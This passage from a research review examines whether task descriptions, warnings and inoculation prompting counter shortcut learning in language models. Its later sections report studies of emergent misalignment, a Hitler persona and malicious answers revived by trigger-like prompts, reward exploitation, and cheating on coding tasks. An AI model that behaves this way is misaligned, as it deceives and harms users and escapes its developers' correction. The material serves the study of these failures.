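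$$\frac{d}{c} = \frac{d}{t-d-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = c + d + 1.$$

For a rule with $d = 5$ unknown numbers, a description with precision 100 is equivalent to about 106 examples. The extra $d + 1 = 6$ examples are needed because random inputs give more information about some parts of the rule than others.

That calculation assumes that the description is certainly about the right task. Suppose instead that the probability is $p$, and that otherwise the description has no connection with the task. With no examples to check it against, the best predictor hedges by multiplying the guesses by $p$. If each unknown number has variance $\tau_0^2$ before anyone reads the description, even a perfectly precise description leaves an error of

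$$(1-p^2)\,\tau_0^2\, d.$$

Using $t < d$ examples instead of a description leaves about $d-t$ parts of the rule unknown and an error of about $(d-t)\tau_0^2$. This equals the description's error when $t = p^2d$, so an unreliable description given before any examples is worth at most about $p^2d$ examples, however precise it is.

In a numerical illustration with five unknown numbers, a description that was certain to be relevant was worth about 106 examples, but a 10% chance that it was irrelevant reduced its value to 4.7 examples. Its value recovered to 83.5 after the predictor had seen 100 examples, because the predictor could use them to check whether the description fitted. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples when an instruction may be wrong. With a shortcut, however, the examples have to distinguish between the possible rules, so a hundred images of cows on grass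 would not help check an instruction to ignore the background.

A description that covers only part of a task can become more useful as examples fill in the rest. One that gave precise guesses for three of the five numbers was worth only 3.2 examples at first, because the other two were still unknown. After 100 examples had supplied much of the missing information, the description was worth 44 examples.

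### Do language models reach that value?

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models use descriptions this well by giving six of them a simpler problem. Each model saw a few numbers drawn from a distribution with an unknown mean and had to predict the next one. The description gave a likely value for the mean, for example around 510 with a standard deviation of 30. The researchers compared the models with an ideal predictor that had the same information.

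The most precise descriptions helped the ideal predictor as much as about 35 examples would. Without reasoning, none of the five models tested gained even a third of that benefit. With reasoning, four of the six models tested (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B) predicted almost as accurately as the ideal predictor. The prompts stated how precise the description was in both conditions, so models without reasoning had the information but gave it the wrong weight.

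A model might also do well by trusting an accurate guess. To test this, the researchers gave the same precise guesses but described them as less precise. For the three models that could be compared directly, the value of the description then fell to 11 to 14 examples, close to the ideal predictor's 13.7, so they were using the stated precision. When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal predictor only with reasoning.

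Most real instructions do not state probabilities, so another task used rules expressed in words. A filing policy sorted messages into folder A or B according to two of six properties, such as whether the message asked for a payment or concerned travel, which gave 60 possible rules. A broad note named one property that the policy used, leaving 20 rules. A specific note named both properties and said which way one of them worked, leaving two. In a third condition, a specific note came with a warning that it had a 50% chance of being wrong. The table shows how many examples each note was worth when the prompt already contained two sorted messages.

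| Note | Ideal predictor | Claude Haiku 5.5, reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Specific | 11.4 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Specific, may be wrong | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 |

The figure for GPT-6 Sol without reasoning is 13.5 because the model learned so slowly from sorted messages that it would have needed many of them to replace the specific note. The figure doesn't show that it used the note best, since its squared error with the note was 0.130, against 0.027 for the ideal predictor.

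The broad note did not help the ideal predictor before it saw any sorted messages. Knowing that travel matters is no help in sorting a message without also knowing whether travel messages belong in A or B. An instruction that only names a relevant feature may therefore need examples to be useful.

None of these experiments included a shortcut that models would be likely to use. They show that recent models can sensibly combine a task description with examples when they reason, but not that the description would overcome a strong tendency learned in pre-training.

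### SpuriVerse

To test a warning against shortcuts that models already have, researchers first need to find some. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for them in the mistakes of GPT-4o, which can answer questions about images:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
2. They asked GPT-4o which of these errors probably came from a spurious correlation, and what the misleading feature was. This left 1,717 questions.
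3. People checked the explanations and corrected the suggested features where necessary, which left 194.
4. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer stayed the same.
5. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max) was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

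The result was 124 shortcuts, each with its original question and ten generated pictures that contain the misleading feature, making 1,364 questions in total. For example, a model says that a person walking with ski poles is skiing, or overlooks someone sitting in the corner because a figure is jumping in the middle of the picture.

The last step is a lenient counterfactual test. With ten pictures of each kind, a 30-point difference is only three pictures. A model with a 50% chance of being right on every picture, with or without the feature, would show such a difference about 13% of the time. With three such models, a question would have about a 35% chance of passing if their errors were independent. Since 64% of the questions passed, luck could explain some of the passes but is unlikely to explain most of them.

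All 15 models tested scored below chance (40.7%) on the original questions, and the best models scored 37.9%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the 15 models scored between 64% and 85%.

GPT-4o tied for the lowest score on the original questions, 15.3%, partly because the selection included only questions it had already got wrong. On the generated pictures, it had the third-highest score, 47.0%. The other models' scores are a fairer measure of how misleading the original questions are, although those models may share some of GPT-4o's weaknesses.

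### Does a general warning help?

Yang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to think step by step. In the other, they warned that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and told the model to describe these features and then answer without using them. They did not specify the features.

| Model and prompt | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
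|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, direct answer | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
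| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

With the warning, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% to 42%, which is only about chance. This rise overstates the warning's effect because the original questions were ones GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, so almost any change that made it reconsider its answers would raise its score. Llama and Qwen, which were not used to select the questions, each gained about 14 points, or 17 to 18 of the 124 questions.

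The warning helped more than step-by-step reasoning in every case, so the gain didn't come just from writing more before answering. It changed accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than two points. But describing misleading features requires a model to look closely at the picture, which might help even without a warning. Testing a prompt for an equally detailed description, with no mention of spurious features, would have separated the two effects.

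The researchers conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem. That is reasonable for these models, all from 2025 or earlier. It may not hold for newer models that reason better, since reasoning helped models use descriptions much better in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

### Comparing the warning with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on many different shortcuts had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the shortcuts and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, averaged over five data splits. Llama-3.2-11B improved from 41.6% to 80.0%. Each test set had only about 25 original questions, but the gains are too large for the small sample size to matter much.

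The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 81.2% to 67.2% for Qwen and from 73.4% to 56.8% for Llama. Adding ordinary questions to the training data reduced both this loss and the benefit. Qwen then scored 64.8% on the original SpuriVerse questions and 74.5% on ordinary ones.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had been relying on shortcuts to answer them. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. The most obvious answer in SpuriVerse is usually wrong, so a model could do well by avoiding it. This would lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. Testing the models on the generated pictures without the misleading feature would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned to use the whole scene should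 do well on them.

### Naming the particular cue

Yang and colleagues did not tell the models which feature to ignore, so their results don't show whether a more specific warning would have worked better. Si and colleagues came closer to testing this by naming individual features in their instructions, but they told the model to use a feature rather than ignore it. A model that cannot follow an instruction to rely on word overlap might still be able to ignore overlap and focus on meaning.

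Other experiments suggest that specific instructions can partly change what a model relies on. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly when told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Wang and Liu told models to use only the football database, but GPT-5.4-Mini still did worse when the database's tables contradicted real-world facts.

A developer can also write a specific instruction only after somebody has found the shortcut, and the instruction covers only the cues it names. A developer who knows about the metal markers on chest X-rays can tell a model to ignore them. But the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied revealed which hospital they came from in too many other ways to list in a prompt.

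## Does a task description still help when the model is trained on flawed data?

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so only the examples in the prompt and what the model learned earlier can counteract a task description. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to predict the labels. If the intended rule and a shortcut both fit the labels, the model can ignore a description of the intended rule without increasing its loss. If some labels are wrong, following the description increases the loss on those examples.

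### A prompted model before and after fine-tuning

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) compared RoBERTa-large before and after fine-tuning in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*. They wrote each NLI example as the premise, a question mark, a gap, a comma and the hypothesis. The model filled the gap with "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral or "no" for contradiction. It could therefore answer before fine-tuning, using what it had learned from ordinary text.

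The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 512 examples per label. They tested it on challenge sets of sentence pairs that share most of their words, including HANS, where a model that relies on word overlap wrongly answers "entailment". The table gives accuracy for the NLI datasets and F1 scores out of 100 for QQP and PAWS, which test whether a model recognises duplicate questions.

| Method | MultiNLI / HANS | SNLI / Scramble Test | QQP / PAWS |
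|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no fine-tuning | 51.1 / 62.6 | 49.7 / 64.7 | 35.4 / 51.8 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned | 84.3 / 54.8 | 88.1 / 50.1 | 82.1 / 29.6 |
| Prompt, fine-tuned with a penalty | 82.7 / 60.2 | 87.6 / 55.4 | 81.5 / 37.1 |
| No prompt, fine-tuned | 81.4 / 52.6 | 86.5 / 49.8 | 80.9 / 26.8 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the ordinary scores but lowered every challenge score. On HANS, the fine-tuned model came close to always answering "entailment", a strategy that scores 50%. On the word-overlap examples, its accuracy reached 100% where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell below 10% where it gives the wrong one. The prompt format still helped slightly, since the model fine-tuned without it scored 2.2 points lower on HANS.

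Utama and colleagues attribute the decline to forgetting, in which fine-tuning on a small dataset overwrites useful knowledge from pre-training. To limit this, they added a penalty for moving the weights $\theta_i$ away from their pre-trained values $\theta_i^*$:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

The penalty restored 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS and lowered the MultiNLI score by 1.6 points. This supports the proposed explanation, although the penalty could also help by keeping the model from fitting the new data so closely.

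The prompt was a fill-in template that linked the labels to familiar words. It did not mention that word order matters or that shared words can mislead. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can remove a useful tendency that a prompt brings out, but it does not show how much of a detailed description's effect would remain after fine-tuning.

### What models learn from written instructions

In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on many tasks, each with a written definition, so that it can perform new tasks from their definitions. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, measured how much the definitions help. They trained T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one experiment, they reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of possible labels and removed the definitions of all other tasks. Models trained and tested this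 way did almost as well as models with the full definitions.

Some of the benefit of instruction tuning came from learning what an answer should look like. On new classification tasks, training with one example per task raised the share of answers that were on the list of allowed labels from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, but picking a listed label at random would have scored 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

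Kung and Peng also made the solved examples in the training prompts incorrect but kept the definitions and training labels correct. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, and a slight difference with 200. In the experiment with reduced definitions, the prompts still contained two correctly solved examples. So the full definitions added little to a list of labels and two examples, but they might matter more without those examples.

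In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) removed particular parts of the definitions and retrained the models each time. The table gives their results on new classification tasks, scored out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer.

| Definition | T5, 770 million parameters | T5, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| None | 53.5 | 55.6 |
| Complete, with its words shuffled | 57.2 | 64.1 |
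| Without information about the labels | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| Without the description of the input | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels | 59.3 | 73.4 |

The complete definitions raised the larger model's score by 15 points and the smaller one's by 7. Information about the labels mattered most. When the label names had also appeared in the training tasks, removing the explanations of what they meant lowered scores by about 13 points, while removing the list of names made no difference. A word like "yes" can mean something different in each task, so the models must have been using some of the definitions' meaning. A few facts about the task worked about as well as full sentences.

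Kung and Peng found a similar mixture in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. Reducing the definitions at test time lowered its score by 3.4 points on classification and 9.6 on tasks that required writing an answer.

A test on newer models is harder to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) trained Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on instructions with missing, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 66.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, after training on damaged instructions and 65.8% after training on clean ones. But it had also scored 65.8% before any of this training, so the MMLU scores are little evidence of what it learned from the instructions. Most of the damage also affected only about a quarter of the words, which often left the meaning clear.

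These experiments suggest that training teaches models to use the parts of an instruction that help predict the answers. That is a problem for a description meant to prevent a shortcut, because the model can predict the answers in flawed data well without using the description.

### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out at test time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including a shortcut for rating restaurant reviews from 0 to 4:

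1. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt listed the topics that the review mentioned, which made the correlation easy to learn.
2. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to predict the ratings. The inoculation prompts described the correlation, for example: "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."
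3. They removed this instruction and tested the model on reviews with the correlation reversed, so that relying on ambiance lowered accuracy.

For comparison, they trained the model with a neutral prompt and tested it with and without a corrective instruction that ratings could be anywhere from 0 to 4 regardless of category. The correction made only a small difference. The least effective of the six inoculation prompts did substantially better, and the most effective recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the correlation. Inoculated models also did much better than the original model, so they had learned something useful from the flawed reviews.

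Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well. This control matters because any extra sentence makes the training prompt different from the test prompt, and that difference alone might make a model learn the shortcut less generally. Inoculation also did better than the alternatives in a version where food was the shortcut and the prompts did not list topics.

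Wording mattered even among prompts that named ambiance. Describing the correlation worked better than telling the model to give such reviews higher ratings, and stating the exact ratings worked slightly worse. In another experiment, the researchers wanted to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to math problems. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the prompt much less effective.

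### Why inoculation can work

Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. An instruction that already leads the model to expect high ratings for ambiance reduces the need to build that expectation into the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away, and measures how much an instruction does it by

$$A = \log \frac{p_{\text{instructed}}(y)}{p_{\text{neutral}}(y)}.$$

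$p_{\text{instructed}}(y)$ and $p_{\text{neutral}}(y)$ are the model's probabilities of answer $y$ before training, with the instruction and with a neutral prompt respectively. If an instruction raises the probability of the correct rating for an ambiance review from 0.2 to 0.4, then $A = \log 2 \approx 0.69$, and training starts with a loss of 0.92 on that example instead of 1.61.

In the restaurant data, the model can still reduce the remaining loss by reading the review, because ambiance separates ratings of 3 and 4 from the rest but doesn't distinguish 3 from 4. If a shortcut determined every label exactly, a very effective inoculation prompt might leave little loss to push the model to learn either the shortcut or the intended feature.

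Wichers and colleagues propose a simple formula for the outcome. Let $T_0$ be how much the original model shows the unwanted behaviour with a neutral prompt, $T_s$ how much it does so with the training instruction, and $T^*$ the level that training on these labels would produce. If a fraction $k$ of the change made under the training prompt carries over to the neutral prompt, the trained model's level with a neutral prompt is

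$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s).$$

The table applies this to invented scores for reliance on ambiance, with $T_0 = 20$, $T^* = 80$ and $k = 1$.

| Training instruction | Reliance before training, with the instruction | Change from training | Reliance after training, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | +60 | 80 |
| Use shoe size | 20 | +60 | 80 |
| Use ambiance | 70 | +10 | 30 |
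| Do not use ambiance | 5 | +75 | 95 |

In the last row, the description is correct but the training data do not support it. Under the formula's assumptions, the model learns to rely on ambiance despite the warning, reaching 80 even when the warning is present at test time. If the warning is removed at test time, the model relies on ambiance more than if it had been trained without the warning. The restaurant experiment did not test this prediction, because the corrective instruction appeared only at test time. The prediction does agree with the general pattern in Utama and colleagues' results, where fine-tuning overrode a better initial tendency.

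The formula also predicts that instructions which bring out the shortcut more strongly before training should suppress it more afterwards. To check this, the researchers measured how much more accurate the original model was on reviews with the training correlation than on reviews with the reversed one. The correlation between this difference and accuracy after inoculation was 0.90. However, they included neutral and irrelevant instructions, so the 0.90 figure may partly reflect the large gap between those and the instructions that named ambiance. In three other experiments, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

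Inoculation can also suppress something the developer wants. In one test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model learned most of the playfulness but little of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. A shortcut that overlaps with the intended feature could cause the same problem.

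### The suppressed behaviour can return

An inoculated model may still learn the unwanted behaviour but show it only with certain prompts. When Wichers and colleagues put the instruction about ambiance back at test time, the inoculated model relied on ambiance more than a model trained without inoculation did.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found leakage and side effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. But inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, which did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

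They also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Calling the model malicious and evil in the training prompts almost eliminated these answers at test time, but a test prompt that described the kind of code the model writes could bring them back.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that prompts with the opposite meaning can also act as triggers. They trained GPT-4.1 on harmless examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format.

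The researchers then added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt (a general instruction placed before the user's question). Restoring the training instruction raised the persona's rate to nearly 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. Results varied widely between runs, and when a different instruction was added in training, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

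A warning to ignore ambiance mentions the same feature as the training prompt, so it could conceivably have the same effect on an inoculated rating model. Wichers and colleagues' corrective instruction slightly improved most of the inoculated models, but it did not mention ambiance.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used the same prompt at test time, about 22% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Including written reasoning in the training data also made misaligned answers less common but did not eliminate them.

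It is hard to judge from a prompt's wording whether it will revive the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that an inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with one describing a malicious assistant. Prompts revived the behaviour more strongly when they produced internal activations similar to those from the training prompt (a rank correlation of 0.89). Text similarity was a weaker predictor (0.67). For a model inoculated against writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

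Replacing the description with an invented word does not solve this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models such a word and used it in the inoculation prompts. The models' misalignment score rose from 0.21 by default to 0.51 when a test prompt mentioned quarantine, an idea related to the invented word. Negating the training instruction often triggered the behaviour too.

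### Attempts to make inoculation more reliable

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes giving the inoculation prompt only to training examples that show the unwanted behaviour. Clean examples get neutral, unrelated or negated prompts, which should teach the model to behave normally across a wider range of prompt wordings. In shortcut learning, the clean examples would probably be exceptions to the shortcut, such as cows on sand, so the method would need information much like the group labels that other remedies use.

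*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a second training stage that restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt. The prompt should then no longer work as a trigger.

A different problem arises when no instruction can bring out the behaviour before training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tested three such cases: a cipher the model did not know, hate speech it refused to write, and a model that did not reliably follow instructions. Inoculation prompting was among the least effective methods in these tests. Wichers and colleagues tested a Qwen model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and none of their prompts made it cheat on coding tasks before training. They therefore could not choose a prompt by how much cheating it caused before training, although some of the prompts still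 worked.

Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach the adapter and keep it fixed while training the model on the flawed data, then remove it. The adapters worked well in all three cases and revived the behaviour less often than prompts did. Across nine tests, they also gave a better average balance between keeping the wanted behaviour and suppressing the unwanted one, but the estimates were too uncertain to show how large the advantage is. An adapter might help with shortcuts that are hard to describe, such as the look of X-rays from a particular hospital, if developers could find data that teach only the shortcut.

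Most of this evidence concerns personas, writing styles or cheating, while the evidence on dataset shortcuts comes mainly from restaurant reviews and one model with 8 billion parameters. Some tests of other behaviour are larger. Riché and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. That misalignment arose because a model exploited flaws in its reward.

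### When nobody has identified the shortcut

Developers can write an inoculation prompt only for a shortcut they already suspect. A wrong guess may do little harm, since Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they inoculated models on restaurant reviews that lacked the correlation. But it also helps little, as with the instructions about food and shoe size.

Training a model to agree with itself is a possible alternative to guessing, but it may not remove a shortcut that the model already uses consistently. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested this approach on models that had learned the ambiance shortcut, though it did not test inoculation prompting. In five of the methods tested, a model produced new training labels, for example by choosing its most confident answer or revising a draft. These methods reduced the models'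 reliance on the shortcut in half of 173 runs and had no systematic effect.

Two other methods trained models to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue, which again requires someone to know the cue. Training for matching answers lowered the failure rate by 13.2 percentage points on average and improved 14 of 20 runs. Training for matching internal activations raised the failure rate by 9.5 points and improved 6 of 20. Neither result was statistically significant, since a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur by chance about 12% of the time.
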